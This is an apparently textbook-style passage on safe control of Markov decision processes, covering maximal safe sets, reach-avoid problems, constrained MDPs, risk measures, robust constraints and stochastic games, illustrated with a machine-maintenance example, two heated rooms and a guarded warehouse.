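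Over three steps, the machine's maximal set is {N} at a tolerated risk of 0.05 and {N, D} at 0.1. Under the policy of never repairing, the set for 0.05 is empty, because even a normal machine's probability of staying safe is slightly below 0.95. Whether a normal machine is safe at the 95 per cent level therefore depends on the policy, so anyone reporting a safe set should state whether it is for the policy in use or the best possible one.

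### When a maximally safe policy exists

A maximally safe policy attains the highest safety probability from every starting state. Such a policy may not exist when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose the operator could make any positive whole number $m$ of extra checks during a repair, and the chance of failure were $0.05/m$. The probability of surviving one step would approach 1 as $m$ increased but never reach it, so no number of checks would be safest.

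Abate and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. For every safe state, every step and every level $\lambda$, the actions whose expected value is at least $\lambda$ must form a compact set, which for numerical actions means closed and bounded. The example violates this condition because the actions that reach 0.99 are all those with $m\ge 5$, an unbounded set. A finite list of actions always satisfies it. Even when the condition fails, the practical loss is small, because for any positive margin some Markov policy comes within that margin of the optimal value from every starting state.

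Continuous states raise a different difficulty, because the recursion averages $V_{k+1}$ over next states, which requires $V_{k+1}$ to be measurable. But $V_{k+1}$ is a supremum over actions, and a supremum over uncountably many actions may not be Borel measurable, even when the function for each action is. The policy that picks the maximising actions may not be measurable either, and then the distribution over trajectories is undefined.

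The standard remedy is to allow a slightly larger class of functions, the universally measurable ones. For any distribution over the states, such a function equals some Borel measurable function except on a set of probability zero, so its average exists. Abate and colleagues show that every step of the recursion produces a function that can be averaged in this way. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) explains that a narrower class of policies would be enough if the starting distribution were fixed in advance, and that the larger class is convenient when one policy has to be good from every starting state. The problem doesn't arise with finitely many actions, because the maximum of finitely many Borel measurable functions is Borel measurable.

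### Two heated rooms

Abate and colleagues tried the recursion on a problem with continuous states. Two rooms each have a heater, but only one heater can be on at a time. The controller has to keep both rooms between 17.5 and 22°C for ten hours, divided into 60 ten-minute steps. At each step it sees both temperatures and the heaters' mode, and gives a command to heat room 1, room 2, or neither.

The temperature $x^i$ of room $i$ follows

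$$x^i_{t+1}=x^i_t+0.022\,(x^j_t-x^i_t)+0.0167\,(6-x^i_t)+c_i h^i_t+w^i_t.$$

The first bracket describes heat exchange with the other room $j$, and the second describes heat loss to the surroundings, which are at 6°C. When the heater in room $i$ is on, $h^i_t$ is 1 and the heater adds 0.8°C per step in room 1 or 0.9333°C in room 2. The noise $w^i_t$ is normal with variance 0.06, a standard deviation of about 0.24°C. In the middle of the range the two rooms together lose about 0.46°C per step, so one heater at a time is enough, but a heater has to be on about half the time and the heating has to keep switching between rooms.

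A command to change mode succeeds with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the system stays in its current mode, and with probability 0.1 it switches to the third mode, which is neither the current nor the commanded one. A command to stay in the current mode always works. As in the one-room thermostat, the old mode still governs the temperature during the step in which the switch takes place.

The researchers computed the maximal safe sets for nine safety levels from 0.5 to 0.97. The published sets are for starts with both heaters off, and the sets for the other two modes are similar. They shrink towards the middle of the range as the required level rises, and they are lopsided because the rooms cool by themselves. With the heaters off, no command can warm the rooms during the first step. If both rooms start at 17.5°C, each leaves the range in that step with probability 0.78, compared with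 0.14 if both start at 22°C. In simulated runs under the maximally safe policy, most temperatures moved towards the centre, and the runs that left the range had started near its edge.

The maximally safe policy may use a different rule at each of the 60 steps, but the computed rules were almost the same except at the end. Abate and colleagues conclude that using the first rule throughout is nearly maximally safe. They infer this from the similarity of the rules and do not give a safety probability for this stationary policy. The rules differ in the last steps because the final command changes only the mode after the last temperature has been determined, so all three commands are equally safe, and the command before it has only one step in which to affect safety.

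The result is useful for building the controller, since a single table of commands is simpler to store and check than 60. But the study computed its safety levels from a model and did not test them on a real system. They also depend on a grid of temperatures, which can introduce error that needs to be checked separately.

### Why a safety figure needs a horizon

The probability that two rooms stay in range depends on the length of time considered. If it is 0.97 for ten hours, and every ten-hour stretch carries the same 3 per cent risk, it would be $0.97^{72}\approx 0.11$ for a 30-day month.

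The machine's safety probability falls to zero as the horizon grows, whatever the operator does. A machine in D fails at the next step with probability at least 0.05. A machine in N moves to D with probability 0.1, so it fails within two steps with probability at least $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. From either working state, the chance of surviving two more steps is therefore at most 0.995, and the chance of surviving $2m$ steps is at most $0.995^m$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows.

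| Horizon in steps | Always repair in D, from N | Always run in D, from N |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.946 |
| 10 | 0.943 | 0.590 |
| 100 | 0.514 | 0.00005 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 |

Under the same policy, the machine has a 98.9 per cent probability of staying safe over a finite horizon but is certain to fail eventually, so a safety probability is meaningful only if its horizon is stated. Over an infinite horizon, the probability is zero under every policy and can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones. If there is no natural horizon, the expected time to failure is more informative. From N, it is 150 steps with repair and 15 without.

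Some systems have a positive probability of staying safe forever. For systems with continuous states and a compact safe set, Lavaei and colleagues report that this probability is zero from every start exactly when the safe set contains no absorbing set, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. The two heated rooms have no absorbing set within their range, because normally distributed noise can push a temperature out of any bounded interval in one step. Where an absorbing set does exist, the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching it before leaving the safe set. But Lavaei and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the literature offered no computational method for finding absorbing sets in continuous systems.

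Infinite-horizon probabilities are also extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose a repair never caused a failure, so that its row in the machine's table were 0.65, 0.35, 0. Always repairing would then keep the machine safe forever with probability 1. If the chance of failure during a repair were one in a million, that probability would be 0. Over a thousand steps, the same change would lower the safety probability by less than 0.001. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) generalizes this by replacing a transition measure $P$ with $(1-\delta)P+\delta\nu$, where $\nu$ is a distribution that gives some probability to unsafe states. However small $\delta$ is, the new system has at least a fixed chance of leaving the safe set at every step, so it eventually leaves. A claim of permanent safety therefore requires certain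 transitions to be impossible, but data can show only that they are rare.

### Reaching a target safely

Often the system must also reach a target state. In Lesser's example, a spacecraft approaching another must stay inside a cone visible from the other craft and arrive without overshooting or colliding. The anaesthesia pump, by contrast, only has to keep the drug's concentration within tolerable limits.

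Problems of the spacecraft's kind are known as reach-avoid problems. Let $G$ be the target set and $S$ the set of safe states outside it. A trajectory succeeds if it enters $G$ within $n$ steps and is in $S$ at every step before that. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010) introduced the formulation that the later literature builds on, in which the probability of success is

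$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{n}\Bigl(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}1_S(s_j)\Bigr)1_G(s_k)\Bigr].$$

The term for step $k$ is 1 only if the system enters $G$ for the first time at step $k$ after a safe approach. At most one term can be 1, so the sum is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The recursion changes accordingly:

$$V_n(s)=1_G(s),\qquad V_k(s)=1_G(s)+1_S(s)\,\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{k+1}(s').$$

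Tkachev and colleagues show that this problem can be rewritten as an ordinary total-reward problem. They add a yes-or-no variable to the state, recording whether the trajectory has already left $S$, either by reaching the target or by failing. A reward of 1 for being in $G$ while the variable is still "no" gives each successful trajectory a total reward of exactly 1, so the established theory of total rewards applies. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues treat the version with an opponent in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*.

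For a degraded machine that should return to N before it fails, repairing is the only useful action. The probability of success is 0.6 within one step, $0.6+0.35\times 0.6=0.81$ within two, and 0.8835 within three. The probability of surviving to the third step and being in N at that step is only 0.7845, because a machine that returns early may degrade again. A requirement can easily be worded so that it is unclear which of these two probabilities it refers to.

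The version with a fixed arrival time is a special case of staying inside a safe set that changes from step to step. *Stochastic reachability of a target tube* (2018) calls this sequence of sets a target tube. For the machine, the tube is {N, D} at the first steps and {N} at the last. The only change to the safety recursion is that the indicator of the set for step $k$ replaces $1_A$. Abate and colleagues suggest using a tube that narrows over time to bring a system close to an operating point and hold it there.

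Without a time limit, reach-avoid probabilities don't generally fall to zero as safety probabilities do. For a fixed policy they can only rise with the horizon, since more time gives more chances to arrive. The probability $v$ that repairs eventually return the degraded machine to N satisfies $v=0.6+0.35v$, so $v=12/13$, or about 0.923. (Its closeness to the three-step safety figure from D is a coincidence.)

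Solving such equations takes some care, because there is no discount factor to guarantee a single solution. Suppose that the operator could also leave a degraded machine switched off, in which case it stays degraded for certain. The equation becomes

$$v=\max(v,\;0.6+0.35v),$$

and every number from 12/13 to 1 solves it. Switching the machine off keeps it out of F but never brings it to N, so the true answer is still 12/13, the smallest solution. Repeated application of the recursion finds this number if it starts from 0 in D. If it starts from 1, it stays at 1 and wrongly promises certain success.

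An analyst can also bound the probability of failure without computing it, by finding a barrier function. This is a nonnegative function of the state that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and whose expected value never increases from one step to the next before the target is reached. The probability of failing before reaching the target is then at most the function's value at the start. For the machine under constant repair, the function can be 0 in N, 0.1 in D and 1 in F. From D, the expected next value is $0.35\times 0.1+0.05\times 1=0.085$, which is below 0.1. A degraded machine therefore fails before returning to N with probability at most 0.1. The exact probability is 1/13, or about 0.077. For continuous states, a suitable function is often hard to find, and one of the required kind may not exist even when the bound is true. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions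 for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) looks for conditions that a continuous function can satisfy exactly when the desired bound holds.

### Requirements about order and timing

Tkachev and colleagues use a power network to illustrate more complicated requirements. Two towns each have a wind farm and an energy store, and they share a nuclear power plant. The controller sets the plant's output and divides it between the towns. In one test, it must fill one town's store to a high level and keep it there while filling the other's, without ever letting either store run empty. It may start with either town. The current energy levels don't show which stage the test has reached.

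Such requirements can be written in linear temporal logic, which adds words for time, such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually", to ordinary logic. "Always $S$" is the safety requirement, and "$S$ until $G$" is reach-avoid. A program can translate each formula into a finite automaton like those used earlier to track history. A rule $\tau$ gives the automaton's next position from its current position $q$ and a label $L(s)$, which says which of the relevant sets the state is in. Combining the automaton with the system gives an MDP with states $(s,q)$ and transition measure

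$$\hat P(s',q' \mid s,q,a)=\begin{cases}P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q'=\tau(q,L(s)),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Tkachev and colleagues prove that the best probability of meeting the requirement is the same in the original system and in the combined one. If the requirement is met when the automaton reaches a final position, the combined problem is to reach a target, and the recursion above solves it. Combining the system with the automaton multiplies the number of states by the number of positions.

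The best policy in the combined system may depend on $q$, so in the original system it may need memory. Suppose the machine has three steps to complete a job that takes two running steps, and it must not have failed by the end. The automaton counts the running steps so far. To do this it must read the operator's actions as well as the states, so the modeller can record the last action in the state. If the machine is degraded with two steps to go and has already run once, the operator should repair it and then run it, which succeeds with probability 0.88, against 0.76 for running it now. If it has not run yet, it must run in both remaining steps, and the probability is 0.64. The best action therefore differs even though the state and the time are the same. Over all three steps, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9835 from N and 0.812 from D.

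Adding a counter to the state can also limit how often something happens. Abate and colleagues suggest this for the heating system, where constant switching would wear out the equipment. The counter records the number of switches so far, and the safe set excludes states where that number is above the limit.

Reaching a final position can't confirm the requirement "always $S$", because the system might still leave $S$ later. It can confirm the negation, "eventually outside $S$", so the analyst minimises the probability of the negation instead. This doesn't help with a requirement such as "the machine returns to N infinitely often", because no finite stretch of a trajectory fulfils or violates it. The combined system then has to visit a target infinitely often, and more general formulas also require it to visit certain other states only finitely often. Computer scientists have long had methods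 for such problems in finite models. For continuous states, Tkachev and colleagues have a full theory of reaching a target once but only a partial theory of reaching it infinitely often, with a solution method for systems that have certain stability properties.

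## Weighing safety against reward

The safest policy repairs the machine whenever it is degraded, however much production is lost. The most profitable policy can be quite different, because in the Bellman equation for reward, a failure counts only as the loss of the reward the machine would have earned. The size of that loss depends on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Best action in D | Value from N | Value from D | Three-step survival from D |
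|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | run | 1.970 | 1.667 | 0.512 |
| 0.9 | repair | 8.400 | 6.622 | 0.923 |

A discount factor of 0.5 is equivalent to a 50% chance that the process ends after each step. The operator therefore plans for two steps on average, and making the machine last longer than that adds little value. The best action changes from running the machine to repairing it when the discount factor rises to about 0.786.

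Raising the discount factor does not reliably make a policy safe. At 0.9, the operator repairs the machine only because a working machine earns a lot. If each repair also cost more than about 1.31, the best policy at 0.9 would go back to running the degraded machine, with the same 0.512 chance of surviving three steps. A higher discount factor also makes the problem harder to solve, since the running time of most algorithms scales with $1/(1-\gamma)$, according to Grand-Clément.

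### Putting a price on failure

The simplest way to account for safety is to subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward when the system fails. Over a single step from D, running earns 1 and fails with probability 0.2, so it is worth $1-0.2C$. Repairing earns nothing and fails with probability 0.05, so it is worth $-0.05C$. The two are equal at $C=1/0.15\approx 6.67$. The operator runs the machine if the penalty is lower and repairs it if the penalty is higher.

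A penalty leaves the problem an ordinary MDP, so all the standard algorithms apply. Choosing $C$ is difficult because few people can say what a failure is worth in units of production, and the same penalty has different effects in different models. For the machine with a discount factor of 0.5 and no time limit, the change from running to repairing comes at a penalty of 3.63 instead of 6.67, because repairing also protects later earnings and avoids later risks.

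In one class of problems, the exact penalty doesn't matter, provided it is large enough. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study systems without randomness and define the viability kernel as the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. They prove that with any penalty above some finite threshold, the optimal controller avoids failure from every state in the kernel and earns as much reward as any safe controller could. This holds because rewards are bounded, which limits what a controller can gain by heading for failure.

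The longer failure takes to arrive, the larger this penalty must be. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 now and causes a certain failure 20 steps later, with no other difference in reward. The discounted penalty must exceed 1, so the penalty must exceed $0.9^{-20}\approx 8.2$ at a discount factor of 0.9, and about a million at 0.5. Massiani and colleagues warn that choosing an enormous penalty to be sure can make a learning algorithm explore badly and the numerical problem ill-conditioned. They recommend the smallest penalty that suffices, though one usually can't compute it. Even so, penalties do well in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods outperformed an algorithm designed for constraints.

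The theorem does not apply to the machine, because the machine can fail whatever the operator does. In this case, a penalty only determines how much production is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk.

### Capping the risk instead

A regulator is more likely to limit the probability of failure than to set a penalty for it. Suppose the limit is 0.1 for the next step. If the operator runs a degraded machine with probability $p$ and repairs it otherwise, it fails with probability $0.05+0.15p$. The best policy within the limit is therefore to run it with probability $p=1/3$, which earns 1/3 on average. With a penalty $C$ for failure instead of a limit, this policy is optimal only when $C=6.67$, and at that penalty every value of $p$ is equally good, including $p=1$, which breaks the limit.

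An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP. It has an ordinary reward $r$, a cost $c(s,a)$ and a bound $d$ on the expected total cost. To solve it, one stops looking at policies directly and looks at how often they use each action. The occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$ of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. With $r(s,a)$ for the expected immediate reward, the problem becomes

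$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_{a}\rho(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

The last line requires visits to a state to balance, since the system is in $s'$ either because it started there or because it arrived by a transition. The objective and constraints are linear in $\rho$, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Dividing the solution's occupancies gives the policy, $\pi(a \mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes out the program in this form and adds that the policy can be arbitrary in states with zero occupancy, because the system never reaches them.

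Policies with memory cannot do better than stationary ones. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, and credits the main results of the theory to Eitan Altman's book on the subject. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that stationary policies are also enough with countably many states, where the linear program has infinitely many variables and must be approximated.

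For the machine, let the cost be the probability of failing at the current step. With a discount factor of 0.5, a start in D and a bound of 0.2, the solution is

$$\rho(N,\text{run})=0.337,\qquad \rho(D,\text{run})=0.846,\qquad \rho(D,\text{repair})=0.618.$$

The operator should run a degraded machine with probability $0.846/(0.846+0.618)\approx 0.58$. This policy has an expected discounted reward of 1.18, between 1.67 for always running and 0.68 for always repairing.

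The bound of 0.2 applies to the discounted cost, not the probability of failure. A failure at the second step counts half, and a failure at the third step counts a quarter. Under this policy the machine fails within three steps with probability 0.27 and is certain to fail eventually. A modeller who wants to discount rewards but not failures needs two discount factors, and then the linear program above no longer applies. The blog post cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard when there are many constraints with different discount factors.

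### Why the best policy tosses a coin

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Without a constraint, a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner. The constraint cuts off part of the polytope, and the best remaining point is often a new corner partway along an old edge. This new corner represents a mixture of the policies at the edge's two ends.

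With one constraint, the operator needs to randomise between two actions in only one state. With $M$ constraints, the optimal policy needs at most $M$ extra actions in total, beyond one per state. A stationary policy may still require randomising again at every visit to a state where it mixes actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes optimal policies that change over time, for which the number of constraints also limits randomisation along any trajectory.

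Choosing actions at random is hard to defend in medicine, as Grand-Clément pointed out, and equally hard to defend in a self-driving car. But the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best random one, and determining whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The blog post proves the hardness result with a problem in which a deterministic policy meets the constraints only if it visits every state of a network exactly once before returning to the start, and finding such a tour is known to be NP-hard.

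The best constrained policy also depends on the probability of each starting state. Suppose again that there is one step and a cap of 0.1, but the machine starts normal or degraded with probability 1/2 each. Always running it now fails with probability $0.5\times 0.2=0.1$, which the cap permits. The operator can therefore run a degraded machine every time, at a risk of 0.2, because the cap applies to the average risk over both starting states. If the machine were known to start degraded, the same cap would allow running it only a third of the time.

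Bellman's principle of optimality says that the rest of a plan should be optimal for the state actually reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that a constraint on expected frequencies can make the only optimal policy violate this principle, and that constraints on every individual trajectory avoid this. A modeller can also impose the frequency constraint separately for each starting state, but this requires more constraints.

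### Searching for the right penalty

Many algorithms handle a constraint by adjusting a penalty, known as a Lagrange multiplier, until the policy just meets the limit. For the linear program above, the right multiplier is 3.63, the same penalty at which the operator switched from running to repairing. Duality guarantees that this multiplier gives the correct optimal value, but the multiplier doesn't determine the policy, because running and repairing are tied at 3.63 and an algorithm may return either.

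*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much as possible in $R_0$, which lies between them. The robot can achieve this by flipping a fair coin at every move. No fixed weights on the time spent in each region ensure this behavior. If the weight on $R_1$ is the largest of the three, the robot stays in $R_1$ forever, and likewise for $R_2$. If all three weights are equal, every policy is optimal, including those that don't divide the time as required.

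Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the multipliers while the robot operates. When it has spent too little time in $R_1$, the weight on $R_1$ rises until the robot goes there. The robot learns in advance what to do for every combination of weights, so the weights become part of its state. The researchers prove that its trajectories then meet the requirements in the long run with probability 1 and that the reward is nearly optimal, although the policy never converges. This suits a robot on patrol but is less suitable where a shortfall means an accident, which good behaviour later can't make up for.

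### A limit on any failure over the horizon

A safety requirement usually covers the whole run, such as "survive three steps with probability at least 0.85". Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, call this a joint chance constraint and distinguish it from a limit on the probability of being unsafe at each step. Adding the per-step probabilities gives a valid upper bound on the probability of being unsafe at some point in the run, but often a loose one. If the machine starts in D and keeps running, it is in F after one, two and three steps with probability 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488. These sum to 1.048, which is useless as a bound because the actual probability of reaching F within three steps is 0.488 and no probability exceeds 1.

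Schmid and colleagues instead add one bit to the state, which records whether the system has been safe so far. For a given penalty on losing the bit, backward recursion finds the best policy. For the machine over three steps from D, without discounting, four plans can be optimal:

| Action whenever in D, at steps 1, 2, 3 | Survival | Expected reward | Penalties that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| run, run, run | 0.512 | 2.44 | below 2.03 |
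| repair, run, run | 0.812 | 1.83 | 2.03 to 3.54 |
| repair, repair, run | 0.896 | 1.53 | 3.54 to 6.67 |
| repair, repair, repair | 0.923 | 1.35 | above 6.67 |

None of these plans has a survival probability of 0.85. The optimal policy randomly picks one of the two middle plans at the start, choosing the safer one with probability 0.45, and earns 1.70 on average. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) finds the critical penalty with a linear program, then mixes two tied policies in this way to reach the required level exactly. The guarantee holds only before the random choice is made, because more than half of all machines will get a plan with a survival probability of 0.812.

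Schmid and colleagues themselves call such policies "controversial". The optimal policy can take risks up to the limit, and it takes them where they add the most reward, so when all the safe actions give little reward, it may choose one that is likely to cause a failure. Once the bit records a failure, no later action can reset it. In the two-room heating problem, if a room's temperature left the allowed range, a controller that also had to save energy would have no reason to bring it back.

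### Safety first, and action filters

Another approach is to find the maximally safe policies and choose the one with the highest reward among them. Nobody has to choose a penalty for failure or a limit on its risk. In the two heated rooms, for example, all commands are equally safe at the last step, so the controller could choose the one that saves the most energy. But this rule would also give up half of all production to reduce the risk of failure by one in a billion, a difference far smaller than the errors in most models. Over an infinite horizon, every policy for the machine has a safety probability of zero, so the rule selects policies by reward alone and doesn't protect the machine. Allowing all policies within a small margin of the safest avoids both extremes, but somebody has to choose the margin.

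A filter, or shield, lets another controller choose actions and blocks those whose computed risk is too high. This is useful because the other controller can be anything, including a learned one that nobody understands, and the same filter works for every task. In a system without randomness, the filter only has to block actions that lead out of the viability kernel. Massiani and colleagues describe two related methods from control engineering, backup controllers and control barrier functions, and note that constructing a valid barrier function can be as hard as finding an optimal controller.

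When outcomes are random, a filter that checks each action separately can fail badly, because it can permit an action on the assumption that later actions will be safe without requiring them to be. Suppose it permits an action if the machine would then survive the remaining steps with probability at least 0.74, provided the operator acts as safely as possible afterwards. Running the machine in D passes at every step, since the safety recursion gave survival probabilities of 0.746, 0.76 and 0.8 with three, two and one steps to go. An operator who wants reward therefore runs the machine every time, and it survives all three steps with probability 0.512.

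The remedy is to work backwards and assume that the operator will later take the riskiest action the filter permits. Running is then permitted only at the last step, and the machine survives with probability 0.896. This filter is stricter than necessary for meeting the 0.74 threshold from the start alone, because it requires 0.74 from every state the machine may reach. The plan "repair, run, run" also exceeds 0.74 from the start and earns more. A threshold of 0.95 would block both actions in D with three steps to go, so a filter also needs a rule for when no action passes, usually to take the safest one available.

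### Three requirements that sound alike

"Keep the risk low" can refer to the expected cost, to the probability of any failure or to the severity of the worst outcomes. The usual measure of the last is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen fraction of worst cases, here the worst 10 per cent. Suppose a plant can choose among three maintenance plans, with damage in thousands of euros a year:

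| Plan | Damage | Expected damage | Probability of any damage | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 with probability 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 8 |
| B | 100 with probability 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| C | 2 with probability 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Only plan A meets a limit of 0.9 on expected damage, only plan B meets a limit of 0.05 on the probability of damage, and only plan C meets a limit of 5 on the average damage in the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. Saying that a plan "meets the risk limit" is therefore ambiguous unless the kind of limit is specified.

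The first two requirements coincide if the cost is 1 for the first failure and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. CVaR is harder to put into an MDP, because whether an outcome is among the worst depends on the total cost of the run. For a total cost $Z$ and a fraction $\alpha$, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(Z-\eta,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

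For a fixed threshold $\eta$, this is an expected penalty on the cost above $\eta$, so it is enough to add the cost so far to the state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses this enlarged state and shows that different penalties reproduce either a limit on CVaR or a limit on value at risk, the cost that a run exceeds with at most a given probability. Value at risk can miss rare disasters. For example, it is zero for plan B at the 10 per cent level, because the damage of 100 occurs with a probability of at most 10 per cent.

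### When the model is uncertain too

All these methods assume the transition measure is known. A cautious planner who knows only an uncertainty set requires the policy to meet its safety limit under the measure in the set that is worst for safety, and evaluates its reward under the measure that is worst for reward. These may be different measures, which breaks the duality that multiplier methods rely on.

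Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a two-state example in which the worst case for the reward differs from the worst case for the requirement. The decision-maker earns 1 per step in $s_0$ but must also spend some time in $s_1$, from which the system always returns to $s_0$ on the next step. One action always stays in $s_0$. The other stays with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75 and otherwise moves to $s_1$. A probability of 0.25 is worst for the reward because the system leaves $s_0$ often, while 0.75 is worst for the requirement because the system rarely reaches $s_1$.

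With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required discounted time in $s_1$ of 0.1, their formulas give a best worst-case reward of 1.727 for stationary policies. The multiplier method gives 1.755, which no stationary policy can reach. In this example, a policy with memory can reach it by picking one of the two actions at random at the start, the second with probability 0.45, and then always taking that action. Some stationary policy would have the same occupancy measure as this mixture if the transition measure were known, but when it is unknown, a stationary policy that matches the mixture at 0.25 doesn't match it at 0.75. The failure of duality depends on the class of policies, and Ma and colleagues mention a proof by other researchers that duality holds for a different class.

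Finding a policy also becomes harder. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) points out that the penalised problem adds up worst cases from different models, so it is no longer an MDP and dynamic programming doesn't apply. Improving a policy in small steps can then get stuck, because a step that improves the reward may worsen the constraint value by as much. The paper instead sets a target for the reward, reduces whichever shortfall is currently largest, and searches for the best target a policy can meet.

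Ma and colleagues' own algorithm also doesn't use multipliers. It improves a constraint whenever the policy violates it in the worst case, and otherwise raises the target for the reward. After $T$ updates, the expected loss of reward is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to the width of the uncertainty set, which doesn't shrink with more computation. Ma and colleagues added this second term after discussion during open peer review exposed an error in the first version's proof.

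The algorithm was tested on a grid where a short path to the target runs close to hazards and a longer path avoids them. During training, the robot always moved in the chosen direction, but during testing it sometimes slipped. The robust algorithm stayed within the safety limit despite the slipping, while the same kind of algorithm without an uncertainty set could violate it.

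## Planning against an opponent

A fixed break-in probability is of little use to the owner of a guarded warehouse, because thieves change their habits when the guard's routine changes. A cautious owner can instead model the thieves as an opponent, a player whose aim is exactly opposed to the owner's. The owner then doesn't need to know anything else about what the thieves want, and the resulting plan has a guarantee that holds whatever they do.

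Suppose the warehouse has two doors. Each night the guard watches one door and a thief tries to break in through one. The table gives the probability that the break-in fails.

| | Thief tries front | Thief tries back |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches front | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Guard watches back | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If the guard always watches the front, the thief will try the back, and the warehouse survives with probability 0.6. If the guard always watches the back, the thief will try the front, and the probability is 0.7. The guard does better by choosing at random. Watching the front with probability 4/11 gives a survival probability of 0.791 whichever door the thief tries. The thief can hold it to 0.791, whatever the guard does, by trying the front with probability 6/11, so 0.791 is the value of the table. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that every finite table of this kind, known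 as a matrix game, has such a value if both players may randomise.

### Shapley's theorem

In a stochastic game, the players' choices tonight also affect the state they face tomorrow. Shapley handled this by adding the future to the table. Let $a$ be the decision-maker's action, $b$ the opponent's, and $r(s,a,b)$ the decision-maker's expected reward, which the opponent pays. The value of the game from each state satisfies

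$$v(s)=\operatorname*{val}_{a,b}\Bigl[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,v(s')\Bigr],$$

where val means the value of the matrix game with one row for each $a$ and one column for each $b$. If the opponent has only one action, the matrix has a single column, its value is its largest entry, and the equation becomes the Bellman equation.

It can be solved by iteration, starting from any guess at $v$. Each round fills in the matrix for each state, computes the values of these matrix games by linear programming, and uses them as the next guess. Suppose the warehouse earns 1 every night it opens, a successful break-in closes it for good, and the discount factor is 0.9. Starting from a guess of 0, the iteration gives 1, 1.71, 2.22, 2.58 and so on, and converges to 3.47.

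The iteration always converges because changing the entries of a matrix game by at most $c$ changes its value by at most $c$. Either player can limit the loss to $c$ by keeping the same random mix. Discounting then multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$ in every round, as it does with one player. With a discount factor of 0.9, 66 rounds are enough to reduce the error a thousandfold.

The solution also gives each player an optimal strategy, which is to play the optimal mix for the current state's matrix game at each step. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) states the modern form of the result, which is that every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a value and both players have optimal stationary strategies. The proof follows the one-player argument, with the optimal mix in place of the best action, and shows that even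 an opponent who remembers the whole history can't push the decision-maker's expected payoff below $v(s)$. The same argument applied to the opponent's strategy shows that the decision-maker can't get more than $v(s)$ if the opponent plays optimally.

For a fixed number of steps, the calculation instead works backwards from the last step, as it does for one player. Renault notes that the optimal strategies are then Markov strategies, which may use a different mix of actions at each step.

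Unlike in an MDP, the players may have to randomise, and it may not be possible to compute exact values. If all the numbers defining a finite discounted MDP are rational, its values are rational too, because the values under the best policy solve a system of linear equations. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) points out that the value of a stochastic game is generally irrational even when the numbers defining it are rational. For example, if we scale rewards so that receiving 1 forever is worth 1, the value of Renault's game with two actions per player, described earlier, is $1/(1+\sqrt{1-\gamma})$. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is irrational and equals about 0.760. A computer can approximate such a number to any precision needed.

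The theorem requires the players to have opposed aims. When they don't, a matrix game has no single value to put back into the equation, and *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that Shapley's iteration then has no counterpart.

### Who sees what before acting

The survival probability of 0.791 assumes that the guard and the thief choose at the same time. If the thief can see where the guard is standing, he tries the other door, so the guard should stand at the back, and the warehouse survives with probability 0.7. If the guard can instead see which door the thief is heading for, the thief should choose the back door, and the warehouse survives with probability 0.9.

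| Who sees the other's choice | Survival for one night | Survival for three nights |
|---|---|---|
| The thief | 0.7 | 0.343 |
| Neither | 0.791 | 0.495 |
| The guard | 0.9 | 0.729 |

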